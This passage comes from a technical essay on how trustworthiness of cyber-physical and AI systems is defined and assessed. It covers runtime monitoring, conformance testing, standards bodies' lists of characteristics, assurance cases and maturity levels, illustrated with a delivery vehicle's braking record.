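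The user score is also ambiguous. If someone types frantically and the system correctly registers distress, De Florio and Primiero count this as high fidelity because the representation matches the facts. Yet they also derive the user score from how far someone's behaviour departs from an expected pattern, which should give frantic typing a low score. A designer has to choose between these two meanings, since a system can track unusual behaviour perfectly.

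The framework needs reference data for normal operation. It can compare only what the system represents, so an undetected pedestrian does not lower this score either. Drift detectors can partly compensate for this because they look for changes in the inputs themselves.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) offers a running score with firmer statistics. The method starts from a probabilistic model of the system, perhaps one that engineers have already used to prove the system safe. That proof depends on the model being accurate, so a monitor checks the model's predictions during operation. Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. After the step, the monitor compares this prediction with what happened and updates the average score.

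One measure of agreement is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. If the model gives the vehicle a 99% chance of braking, braking adds (0.99 − 1)² + (0.01 − 0)², or 0.0002, while failing to brake adds about 1.96. A lower score is better. If the model is right, the score averages 0.0198 in the long run. At the autumn braking rate of 97.8%, the average rises to about 0.043.

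The monitor also puts an interval around the average that, with high probability, contains the true rate at every step of an unlimited run. If engineers instead recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every encounter, it would sooner or later exclude the true rate by chance and raise a false alarm. Protecting against this requires a wider interval. Under Henzinger and colleagues' formula, with a 5% chance of error, the interval after the 1,000 autumn encounters would extend about 0.06 either side of 0.043. It would not yet rule out 0.0198, although the single test at the end of the season gave a clear result.

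The score depends on both how predictable the system is and how good the model is. A vehicle that never missed would score 0.0002, better than one that matched the model exactly. Henzinger and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares the model with a second model on the same events, and it often identified the better one after a few hundred observations. They evaluated their monitors on standard benchmark models and toy examples, not on vehicles. The method works only if each new state is fully observed, and because it averages over the whole history, a long record of good performance can delay the response to a recent decline.

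### Learned components

These measures do not require reading a component's internal numbers, which makes them attractive for learned components. The main obstacle to conformance testing is obtaining a reference model. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) build one from data in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their model predicts a range of possible outputs, called a reachable set, at each moment. It conforms to the real system if the system's outputs always fall inside that range.

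Lützow and colleagues tried this on a car-brake test bench, with eight runs that varied in temperature and included wet and corroded brakes. They treated the hydraulic unit, which turns a commanded pressure into actual brake pressure, as a black box and trained a small neural network to imitate it. Because the network's predictions were slightly off, they added error terms and calculated bounds for them, so that the predicted ranges contained every recorded pressure while staying as narrow as possible. These ranges were wider than those from a physics-based model of the brake, because the black-box approach uses less knowledge of the component.

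Lützow and colleagues also give a lower limit on how often a new run should stay inside the ranges. With *p* fitted parameters and *m* test runs, the expected coverage is at least

1 − p / (m + 1)

Lützow and colleagues fitted the physics-based model's six bounds to six runs. The model's ranges also contained the other two runs, but the formula gives a guarantee of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. For the neural network, with 18 bounds and eight runs, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. A 99% guarantee with 18 bounds would take 1,799 runs. Lützow and colleagues say that eight runs demonstrate the workflow and that useful guarantees would need many more, under more varied conditions.

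Lützow and colleagues then doubled a setting in the pressure controller, as a software update might. In a new run the pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old ranges did not fully contain it, so the method detected the change in behaviour. They then widened the ranges until the new run fitted.

Conformance testing usually checks whether an implementation stays close to its model, as Abbas and colleagues do. Lützow and colleagues instead adjust the model until it encloses the implementation's behaviour. Almost any system conforms to a model with wide enough ranges, so conformance here doesn't show that the behaviour is acceptable. Engineers check that separately, by testing whether the ranges overlap with a region they have marked as unsafe. For example, if the delivery vehicle's predicted stopping point widens from 8–10 metres to 8–13 metres, the model conforms again,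 but the engineers can no longer show that the vehicle will stop in time for a pedestrian 12 metres away.

Staying inside the range at every moment is also a fairly weak form of agreement. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) describes it alongside two others. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to match the measurements at all time steps. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce each step from the state measured just before it. If a vehicle's measured speed jumped from the top of the range to the bottom in a hundredth of a second, it would still be inside the range, although perhaps no single run of the model could produce that jump.

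The coverage guarantee holds only if shuffling the new runs together with the recorded ones would leave their joint distribution unchanged, and drift violates this condition. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) distinguishes a guarantee about a model from a guarantee about the real system in its surroundings. The first implies the second only under stated assumptions, one of which is that data in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. That assumption failed for the delivery vehicle when the days got shorter.

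Recent work on temporal logic tries to relax this assumption. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* combines robustness with prediction intervals that adapt as conditions change, and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also allows for a shift between calibration and use. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) learns the formulas themselves from recorded trajectories and corrects for differences between those recordings and the data in operation. This helps when nobody has written a requirement down, but a formula learned from a fleet's past behaviour describes what the fleet usually did. If its drivers habitually stopped too close to pedestrians, that distance could become the standard.

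Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers should apply conformance testing to whole systems, because a learned component's accuracy is limited evidence of safety. Suppose a vehicle's pedestrian detector is right in 99% of camera frames, at 30 frames a second. If the errors are scattered, the vehicle misses a pedestrian for only a thirtieth of a second at a time and still brakes. If the errors come in runs of 30, it can travel 14 metres without detecting anyone in its path. The detector's accuracy is the same either way, and only a test of the whole vehicle's motion would show the difference. Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda and acknowledge that such tests rely on translating camera images into objects and distances, a step that remains uncertain.

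## Trustworthiness as a set of characteristics

People want more from a system than correct operation, so many standards bodies define trustworthiness by listing the characteristics a system should have. For example, a delivery vehicle that brakes for every pedestrian could still record the faces of everyone it passes or be vulnerable to hackers.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, supports treating trustworthiness as a set of characteristics by giving examples of undesirable systems, such as one that is secure but unfair, or accurate but opaque. Engineers who define trustworthiness by intended behaviour could write fairness and openness into the specification, but only if they remember to. A standard list prompts a manufacturer to consider privacy even if the customer asked only about brakes.

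Lists also make it easier to divide the work. *The Industrial Internet of Things* (Industrial Internet Consortium, 2019) includes a sample chart in which exactly one department is accountable for each characteristic, such as the legal department for privacy and the operations department for safety.

Each characteristic can have its own test, too. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), which the European Defence Agency published, gives a formula for availability:

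availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

If the braking function runs for an average of 990 hours before a fault and takes 10 hours to recover, its availability is 99%. This is a different measure from the 99% in the braking requirement, because a function can be working normally and still miss a pedestrian.

Once a characteristic has a name and a measure, managers can see what they would give up to improve it. In a Fujitsu factory that the Industrial Internet Consortium analysed, slowing the assembly line would give workers more time to reconfigure the machines and so reduce stress injuries, but it would also lower productivity.

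### The main lists

The table compares five lists. The EU list comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019.

| List | Systems covered | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (2017) | Cyber-physical systems | Security, privacy, safety, reliability, resilience |
| Industrial Internet Consortium (2019) | Industrial systems connected to the internet | The same five |
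| EU expert group (2019) | AI | Human agency and oversight; safety and technical robustness; privacy and the governance of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; accountability; the well-being of society and the environment |
| NIST (2023) | AI | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
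| TAID Working Group (2025) | AI in defence | 45 numbered properties in five groups: systems and software engineering, security, safety, AI development, and model engineering |

The length of a list depends partly on how its items are grouped. NIST's seven entries for AI name eleven qualities, because several entries join two. The lists differ more in content. No characteristic has an entry under its own name in all five. Safety comes closest, but the defence list uses it only as a heading for properties such as autonomy, certification and the sovereignty of EU member states, and none of that list's 45 numbered properties is simply that the system does not endanger people.

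The two lists for physical systems have no entry for fairness or transparency, which all three AI lists cover in some form. Ramli and Törngren (2022), in *Towards an Architectural Framework and Method for Realizing Trustworthy Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that this division no longer makes sense because cyber-physical systems contain more and more AI. Their list combines technical attributes with transparency, fairness and respect for human autonomy. They also report the criticism that the EU guidelines leave unclear how being reliable relates to being ethical, and whether the algorithm or its developer should be trustworthy.

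NIST's list of AI trustworthiness characteristics may soon change. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported in February that the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, was preparing "targeted modifications" to align NIST's AI risk management framework with the administration's AI agenda. Nine trade associations asked the department to keep the framework's core structure, partly because it gives companies a common language. NIST's *Draft Concept Note Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Trustworthy AI*, released in April 2026, still bases planned guidance on critical infrastructure on the existing characteristics. In summer 2026, NIST's website still carried the 2023 list, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

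### From a list to a verdict

Before using a list of characteristics to judge whether a particular vehicle is trustworthy, someone has to decide what counts as meeting each one and how they combine.

In Balduccini and colleagues' logic for the 2017 list, engineers attach properties that they can check to each concern. A single failure, such as missing encryption, makes every concern above it fail, up to trustworthiness itself. A concern counts as satisfied unless something beneath it fails, so if nobody attaches a property to privacy, the logic treats privacy as satisfied.

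The main example is a car that uses a camera to keep in its lane. The camera can record at 25 or 50 frames a second, but the basic model is likely to drop frames if it records at 50 while using encrypted memory. Suppose the car has the basic model, records at 50 frames a second, encrypts its memory and uses secure boot, which stops unauthorised software from loading at start-up. Balduccini and colleagues conclude that this car is trustworthy, because encryption satisfies confidentiality and secure boot satisfies integrity. Yet the car is dropping frames it needs to stay in its lane. The dropped frames count against its functionality, which the NIST framework treats as an aspect separate from trustworthiness.

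The method finds the car trustworthy, but anyone who defines trustworthiness as doing what was intended would not. The method can also check whether a system satisfies all the aspects together, and the car fails that test. Engineers could also classify the lost frames under safety or reliability, and then the car would fail on trustworthiness too. The verdict therefore depends on how engineers classify each property as well as on how the car behaves.

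In another version of the example, the camera runs at 25 frames a second until a cyberattack forces it up to 50. The logic predicts that the car will lose frames and that its navigation system will shut down, and it identifies replacing the basic camera as a remedy. These results are useful to an engineer, but the attack leaves the encryption and secure boot in place, so by the same rules the car is as trustworthy after the attack as before.

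The method handles change over time well. Each fact holds at a numbered time step, so engineers can reassess the system after any event, and sensors can supply the facts continuously. If engineers attached the 99% braking requirement to safety, the delivery vehicle would satisfy it in summer and fail it in autumn. The failure would propagate up to trustworthiness without anyone changing the tree.

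A metric proposed for the US Department of Defense assesses the developers' work instead of the system's properties. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, describe checklists that the test lead completes with the programme manager and other experts. One checklist has 14 items about the system's requirements, including whether end users helped develop the requirements, whether procedures exist for monitoring performance and deciding when to retrain, and whether the model can be swapped out.

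The answers lead to advice on testing. If the developers have defined the hardware's limits, testers should test up to those limits; otherwise, they should test until the hardware fails. If the procedure for replacing the model is documented, an AI expert should examine it; if not, the testers should ask for a live demonstration. Pomales and Charnetzki call the metric quantitative, but their slides contain no formula for a score. The metric produces recommendations, which they still want to validate in pilot projects.

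The last assessment must happen before the testers settle their strategy, so the metric cannot reflect the test results. A team could tick all 14 boxes and still build a vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians. But the checklist can show whether anyone has prepared for the next version, which tests of the current version would miss. That matters for a vehicle whose detector will need retraining before autumn. "Trustworthiness" is a misleading name for the metric, which is best understood as a guide to where testers should look.

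### One word, several meanings

Máté and colleagues counted from five to more than forty characteristics in different lists, and even lists that share a word can use it differently. NIST separates explainability, which concerns the mechanism that produced an output, from interpretability, which concerns what the output means given the system's purpose. A log entry reading "braked: pedestrian ahead" would help with interpretability but would contain little about how the detector recognised the pedestrian. The TAID Working Group defines interpretability in terms of "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability", although it also lists explainability separately.

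Avizienis and his co-authors treated dependability as the broad goal, essentially equivalent to trustworthiness, but in the defence list it is one of 45 properties and means the ability to perform as and when required.

The Industrial Internet Consortium defines trustworthiness as the "degree of confidence one has" that a system will perform as expected despite disturbances, errors, faults and attacks. Read literally, this describes trust rather than trustworthiness. The driver whose camera had been tilted for months was confident in her vehicle, and under this definition her confidence would make it trustworthy. The consortium presumably means justified confidence, since it expects confidence to come from assurance that safety, security and the other characteristics are under control.

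A characteristic needs a measure as well as a clear definition. In the defence list, 14 of the 45 numbered properties have no measure, including predictability, usability and causality. Two assessors could agree on the definition of predictability and still have no common way to decide whether a vehicle is predictable enough.

### Conflicts and totals

Characteristics can also conflict. Ramli and Törngren point out that authentication and encryption take time, which can slow a safety function that has to respond quickly. Suppose an update makes the delivery vehicle's brakes check that each command comes from the vehicle's own detector. The check blocks commands from the stranger with the laptop, but it takes 0.05 seconds, and at 14 m/s the vehicle travels another 0.7 metres in that time.

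To decide whether the update makes the vehicle more trustworthy, someone has to weigh the loss in safety against the gain in security. Suppose assessors score both versions out of 100:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 92 | 86 |
| Security | 60 | 84 |
| Average with equal weights | 76 | 85 |
| Average with 90% of the weight on safety | 88.8 | 85.8 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 84 |
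| Reaches a minimum of 90 for safety | Yes | No |

The update improves the equally weighted average and the lowest score, but it lowers the average that favours safety and puts the vehicle below the safety minimum. The old version has the higher weighted average whenever safety has more than 80% of the weight. No further test of the vehicle could show which weight is right. The scores also depend on a less obvious choice, because nothing in nature makes six points of safety comparable with six points of security.

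NIST gives several hints about how to combine its characteristics, but no rule. A system must be valid and reliable to be trustworthy. NIST also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which suggests using the lowest score. Yet it wants organisations to balance the characteristics against each other, which conflicts with a strict weakest-link rule, because under that rule improving anything except the weakest characteristic achieves nothing. NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it. The resolution depends on the values at stake and should be transparent and justifiable.

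Even if every entry has the same weight, a characteristic's share of the total depends on how the list is divided. Safety would count for 20% of the total on a list of five and about 14% on a list of seven. The EU group regards its seven requirements as equally important, but splitting any of them in two would increase that requirement's share. The defence list includes accuracy as its own entry, as the measure of "model correctness", and as one of eight considerations under "quality", so an assessor who added up the scores would count it three times.

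The Industrial Internet Consortium's method lists the measurements separately in a row of figures, called the assessment vector, and compares them with a row of targets. In the Fujitsu factory, one target is to keep delays from unexpected machine downtime below 10% of the operating time over a month. Cloud storage has a separate target, commonly at least 99% availability. Because the measurements are not averaged, good cloud storage cannot make up for a broken assembly line.

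To give managers a summary, the consortium reduces each characteristic to a single figure and compares it with a minimum set by law or other binding rules, and with a higher target. Requiring every figure to reach its minimum is the same "and" rule that Balduccini and colleagues use, except that it applies to measurements and someone has to choose the thresholds. This seems the most defensible way to get a verdict from a list, because a high privacy score can't make up for a dangerous vehicle, but trade-offs above the minimums are still possible. Its weakness is that a company could meet its targets by lowering them, provided it stayed above the minimums. The consortium allows managers to revise either the trustworthiness targets or the business ones when the trustworthiness targets conflict with costs or business performance.

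### Weights that depend on the context of use

Defenders of lists can reply that the characteristics need not have the same weights in every system. NIST says that the balance depends on the context of use and that all the characteristics rarely apply in a single setting. The Industrial Internet Consortium reports that most industrial sites put safety first and the reliability of the physical process second, and that expectations of privacy differ between Europe and the United States. Its analysis of the Fujitsu factory omits privacy and resilience because neither is a significant concern there.

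Ramli and Törngren compare two road junctions with smart traffic lights. At one, the system manages congestion and collects traffic data for later analysis, perhaps with cameras. At the other, it gives priority to emergency vehicles. Privacy is a concern at a junction with cameras, while an ambulance crew needs the priority signal to work at any hour and reject forged requests. It would therefore make little sense to give privacy, availability and security the same weights at both junctions.

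This answers the complaint that lists lack universal weights, but people in the same context can still disagree about the weights. A courier company and a pedestrian on the same street may weigh a late parcel against a needless stop very differently. The reply also implies that a vehicle that moves from a fenced depot to a residential street, where privacy matters more, may become less trustworthy although every measurement of it stays the same. Assessors should at least fix the weights and minimums for each setting before they see the results, for the same reason that a manufacturer should not choose the intended braking rate after seeing the autumn figures.

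### Entries that deal with change

Resilience is the entry that most obviously concerns change, and four of the five lists name it. Their definitions treat the delivery vehicle's autumn decline differently:

| List | What resilience requires | Whether the autumn decline counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (2017) | Coping with unexpected conditions, if necessary at a reduced level | Only if autumn is unexpected |
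| Industrial Internet Consortium (2019) | An acceptable level of service despite disruption | Only if shorter days are a disruption |
| NIST (2023) | Withstanding unexpected events or changes in environment or use, or degrading safely | Only if autumn is unexpected |
| TAID Working Group (2025) | Quick recovery after an incident | No, because there was no incident to recover from |

The term "resilience" fits sudden trouble, such as a power cut or an attack, better than slow, predictable change. Shorter days, for example, are expected and hardly a disruption.

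Robustness fits the case better. NIST uses an international definition, the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". By that standard the vehicle was not robust even in summer, because it did much worse at dusk than in daylight. The TAID Working Group instead requires systems to maintain their performance under *any* circumstances, a requirement no pedestrian detector could meet in thick fog.

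The defence list also includes representativeness, which a data set can lose even if the data stay the same. A data set is representative when its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the inputs in actual use. If 5% of the vehicle's training images showed dusk, they represented summer well but not autumn, when 23.5% of encounters took place at dusk.

For a property called stability, the TAID Working Group recommends the population stability index, a standard way to compare two distributions. With *e* as the share of each category in the earlier period and *a* as its share in the later one, the index is:

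PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

In summer, 95% of the vehicle's encounters are in daylight and 5% are at dusk. In autumn, the shares are 76.5% and 23.5%. The index comes to about 0.33, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift, so it would have given a useful warning. But it does not measure stability in the working group's sense, which is that small changes in the training data or inputs have little effect on the model. The index could rise every autumn even if the detector were frozen and perfectly stable in that sense.

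*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, lists adaptability as a separate entry alongside safety, security and privacy. It divides adaptability into continuous learning and distribution shift, a term that covers data drift. Listing adaptability separately makes drift harder to overlook, but it also creates another possible conflict. The Industrial Internet Consortium describes a similar conflict with software updates, where security requires frequent updates but stability requires few changes and extensive validation of each. A vehicle that retrains every week may adapt well to autumn conditions but never keep one version long enough for anyone to test it thoroughly.

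None of the five lists sets a date or threshold at which an earlier assessment stops being valid. The TAID Working Group recommends periodic audits for concept drift, but it does not suggest how often to do them or what should happen to the system's approval if an audit finds drift. NIST refers to ongoing testing or monitoring and wants reliability to last for the system's entire lifetime.

The Industrial Internet Consortium comes closest to an expiry rule, because it requires companies to update their analysis when its inputs change. Companies should also warn anyone who relies on their data. For example, if the original source of a weather feed changes, users of the feed should reassess their own systems. Under this rule, the delivery vehicle's makers would have to reassess it if its street maps came from a new supplier. They would have to reassess it when the days got shorter only if they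 had counted the mix of light conditions as an input and kept monitoring it.

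## Trustworthiness as expectations shown to be met

An assessment of trustworthiness that can expire is a judgement about evidence, and one international definition makes evidence part of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that engineers usually cite as TS 5723, defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". By this definition, a delivery vehicle that brakes for every pedestrian is not trustworthy unless someone can show that it does.

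### What the definition requires

A good record is not enough to show that a system has an ability, because a vehicle that drives on quiet streets for a week without hitting anyone may only have been lucky.

"Expectations" is broader than "requirements". A pedestrian who has never seen the vehicle's specification still expects it to stay off the pavement. Expectations differ between settings, so the vocabulary lets the relevant characteristics vary with context and gives 15 examples, from accountability to usability. Fairness is not among them, but stakeholders who expect it could add it. One of the vocabulary's two definitions of resilience covers maintaining functions through "internal and external change". Shorter days are an external change, so the autumn decline would count against the vehicle under this definition, although several of the definitions compared earlier did not cover it.

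"Verifiable" includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence, which rules out a driver's feeling that the brakes are good. It is weaker than "verified". If the fleet stores video of every encounter but nobody has watched it, the braking rate is verifiable but unverified. However, the definition has a note that the relevant characteristics "need verification", which suggests the stronger reading.

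In the summer, the vehicle braked in 992 of 1,000 encounters, which left only about a 67% probability that its true rate was at least 99%. If the true rate was that high, the vehicle met the definition on the weaker reading, because further testing could have confirmed it. It did not yet meet the definition on the stronger reading.

### Why evidence might belong in the definition

Suppose two makers sell vehicles that brake equally well. One lets outside reviewers compare its logs with street video, and the other keeps no records. A town choosing between them has good reason to rely on the first but not the second. If trustworthiness is what makes a system deserve trust, it seems odd to call their vehicles equally trustworthy.

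Whether people can check a system's performance also affects how well it performs later. The vehicle with the tilted camera kept performing badly for months because nobody could see that anything was wrong. People are more likely to repair a vehicle's faults if they can check its performance.

The argument is even stronger for learned components. Nobody can check a pedestrian detector by reading its fitted parameters, so people learn how it behaves on new images mostly from tests and records. Calling an untested detector trustworthy is a guess, and the definition requires whoever makes the claim to support it with evidence.

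The opposing view is that a thing can be sound before anyone has proved it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit, compares machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. The bridge had a certain strength whether or not anyone knew what it was.

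### Tate's separation of trustworthy from assured

Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The people meant to work with it will also dependably use it correctly.

The third condition makes the user part of the assessment. A self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom cannot be trustworthy, however good its software, because people are bad at that task. Tate also describes AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in medical images during controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection rates, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

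None of the three conditions is about evidence. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much assurance a system has depends on whose trust matters, how much confidence they need given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. A system can therefore be trustworthy without being assured, and the reverse is also possible because well-supported confidence can still be wrong.

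*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, separates assurance from trustworthiness in the same way. It describes assurance as providing a compelling case for a system's trustworthiness, which would make little sense if the case were part of the trustworthiness it supports.

This disagreement is partly about words. People who follow the ISO/IEC definition can still call an unproven vehicle reliable, and Tate would not let an authority approve it. But his vocabulary has the practical advantage of separating an unsafe vehicle, which needs re-engineering, from an unproven one, which needs testing. The ISO/IEC wording is better suited to a contract or a certificate, where a supplier should get no credit for an ability that nobody can check.

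### Building an assurance case

The usual way to present the evidence is an assurance case. JFAC, a US defence body for hardware and software assurance, defines this as a structured set of arguments, with corresponding evidence, demonstrating that claims are satisfied. Safety and cybersecurity engineers routinely use assurance cases, and Tate says that ISO and the engineering association IEEE have adopted them as the preferred way to establish trustworthiness.

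Suppose that the makers of the delivery vehicle write a small one at the end of the summer:

| Part | Braking function |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 brakes in at least 99% of encounters with a pedestrian who steps into its path |
| Conditions | Daylight, city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h |
| Argument | The recorded encounters resemble those the claim covers, so the recorded rate is a good guide to the future rate |
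| Evidence | 946 stops in 950 daylight encounters |
| Assumptions | The record includes pedestrians the detector missed; the camera stays aligned; drivers return to the depot before dusk |

The claim specifies a software version because evidence about version 4 may not apply to version 5. The conditions exclude dusk, when the vehicle braked in only 46 of 50 encounters. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) likewise ties the assurance argument to the operational design domain throughout a system's life, and includes restrictions on use as part of that argument.

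The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If the vehicle had stopped 946 times in 950 for a dummy on an empty test track, the percentage would be the same but would support the claim much less.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 98.9% to 99.8%, so the vehicle narrowly fails the strict rule, which requires the whole interval to lie above 99%. The makers should say so in the case and let the regulator decide whether to insist on that rule.

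Writing down the assumptions lets a critic identify exactly where the case fails. If a knock tilts one vehicle's camera, the figures in the evidence are still correct, but they no longer support the claim for that vehicle because an assumption has become false. The assumption about the record needs its own evidence, such as a comparison with roadside video, because the vehicle's log omits anyone the detector missed.

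This case covers only the first of Tate's conditions. A full case would also need evidence about needless braking and whether drivers leave the function switched on. Tate thinks this approach makes vague demands for transparency more precise. An explanation such as "braked: pedestrian ahead" is useful when it helps a driver rely on the vehicle appropriately, or when it makes a particular stakeholder more confident in a particular claim.

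### Certification by measured uncertainty

In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (2026), Darling, Hesu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories propose a way to grade such evidence for embodied AI, by which they mean AI with a physical presence, such as a vehicle or a drone. Their scheme pairs each of NIST's characteristics with each stage of development, from requirements to monitoring, so assessors would examine "robustness at the testing stage" separately from "privacy at the deployment stage". Each characteristic would have its own scale of levels, with specific evidence required to reach each level.

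Their sketch of a ladder for robustness has five levels:

1. Informal claims based on a few scenarios.
2. Documented tests covering the identified operating conditions.
3. Systematic tests in which measurements guide the choice of scenarios, with quantified limits on performance.
4. Formal statistical guarantees, validated across the operating domain, with monitoring during use.
5. Mathematical proofs about components that combine into guarantees for the whole system, with formally verified safety mechanisms.

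As sketched, this ladder mostly grades how well the developers know a system's robustness. A vehicle with a statistical guarantee that it brakes in at least 90% of encounters could rank higher than one that brakes in 99.5% but is backed only by documented tests. The levels would also need minimum performance figures before anyone could use them to approve a vehicle.

Darling and colleagues use uncertainty as their example of a measurement. One way to estimate it is to train several models on the same task and see how much they disagree. Uncertainty is low if five pedestrian detectors all find a person in an image, and high if only three do. Developers could write a limit into the requirements, such as keeping uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather. The running system could use the same measurement to decide when to call a human or behave more cautiously, and a gradual rise over months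 could indicate a worn sensor or a change in the inputs.

Their case study is a system that detects drones, for example near airports. Missed drones are a security threat, while frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore alerts. Real images that cover every type of drone, terrain, light and weather are expensive to collect, so the team generates synthetic ones. They find the images on which the models are most uncertain, generate more like them, retrain the models and measure the uncertainty again.

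So far they report only a preliminary finding that the model is less likely to be correct when its uncertainty is high, and they give no figures for how strong the relation is. The method depends on this relation, but certification depends more on how many errors occur when uncertainty is *low*. Five detectors trained on images without wheelchairs could all miss a wheelchair user, and because they agreed, uncertainty would be low. If retraining on synthetic images reduces uncertainty, tests on real images would still be needed to show that errors had fallen too.

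The certification scheme is a proposal, and Darling and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know which features of an image cause the uncertainty, where to set the threshold for an alert, how much testing is enough, or how to turn a finding such as high uncertainty over forest at dusk into a maturity score.

### Levels for a bounded claim

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the company Xspark AI and several Chinese universities, offers a scale of trustworthiness levels for whole systems. A level applies to a claim about a particular system doing a particular task in a stated environment, with stated authority and supporting evidence. The same robot can therefore have one level in a warehouse and a lower one in a hospital.

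| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, whatever the demonstrations look like |
| T1 | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within physical limits, under continuous supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help |
| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions, including noticing when those conditions no longer hold |
| T4 | Several tasks or combinations of skills, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
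| T5 | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change under controlled procedures |

Assessors would look at capability, safety, dependable engineering, evidence and the management of the system in use. The safety-critical dimension with the weakest support limits the overall level, so excellent performance can't make up for missing evidence.

To stop a high completion rate from hiding dangerous behaviour, the survey recommends a "safe-success rate":

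safe-success rate = (trials completed without an unacceptable violation) / (all trials evaluated)

If the delivery vehicle completes 970 of 1,000 trips but mounts the pavement on 20 of the completed trips, its completion rate is 97% and its safe-success rate is 95%. The survey also separates safe failures, such as abandoning a trip and parking, from unsafe ones, such as hitting somebody.

A system may also move down the ladder when evidence expires, monitoring becomes unavailable, an incident remains unresolved, or its configuration or operating domain changes. This supplies part of the expiry rule that the lists of characteristics lacked, although the survey leaves the thresholds and the conditions for reassessment to standards for each domain.

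The levels also combine the strength of the evidence with how much the system does without help, although the two can vary independently. Emergency braking, for example, is a single skill in a vehicle with a human driver, so a strict reading of the definitions would keep it at T2 even after ten million well-documented encounters. But the survey also allows a narrowly capable industrial system to support a T4 claim if its domain is tight enough and its validation extensive, so two assessors could reasonably grade the same braking system differently.

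The survey presents the hierarchy as an analytical tool, not a certification scheme. Its examples, such as a warehouse robot for T3, illustrate the levels but do not show that independent assessors would agree on a grade or that systems with higher grades cause less harm.

### Cases that change with the evidence

An assurance case written before deployment describes the system and its surroundings as they were then. Zheng and colleagues propose "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from operation can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. This requires the case to link each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence.

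In the braking case, one season's evidence does several of these things at once. In autumn the vehicle braked in 762 of 765 daylight encounters. Combined with the summer record, that is 1,708 of 1,715, with a 95% interval of about 99.2% to 99.8%. The daylight claim now passes the strict rule that it narrowly failed before. But the same logs contain 235 encounters at dusk, so the assumption that drivers return before dusk is false, and the claim no longer covers the way people use the vehicle.

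Zheng and colleagues add a subtler case. Suppose the vehicle warns its driver when the detector's uncertainty exceeds a threshold that testers chose using summer data. When conditions change, the threshold may no longer separate good detections from bad ones. Part of the argument for the vehicle's safety is then unsupported until someone tests the threshold again, although the vehicle may still be safe.

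They also want cases to show how far a change spreads. If a new detector still meets the braking software's requirements, such as finding a stated share of pedestrians within a stated distance, engineers may need to check only the detector. If the update changes what the detector's messages mean, several claims may fail together. The case would keep formal proofs, test results and field records separate, because combining them into a single confidence score would hide which assumptions each depends on.

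This too is a research agenda. Zheng and colleagues say researchers still have to develop, among other things, rules for how evidence should strengthen or cancel a claim. Some of the methods needed already exist, and they cite 2019 work by Tran, Cai and colleagues that verified safety properties of learned controllers, with an emergency-braking system as one case study. Such a proof covers the controller together with a mathematical model of the vehicle, and could support one branch of an assurance case. It does not show that the whole case would stay accurate through years of updates and changing seasons.

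### Evidence chosen to please

If systems are judged trustworthy on the basis of evidence, manufacturers have a reason to select favourable evidence. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate cites this as an example of an assurance argument aimed at public feeling. Anyone could verify who was on board, but the passenger list was irrelevant to regulators.

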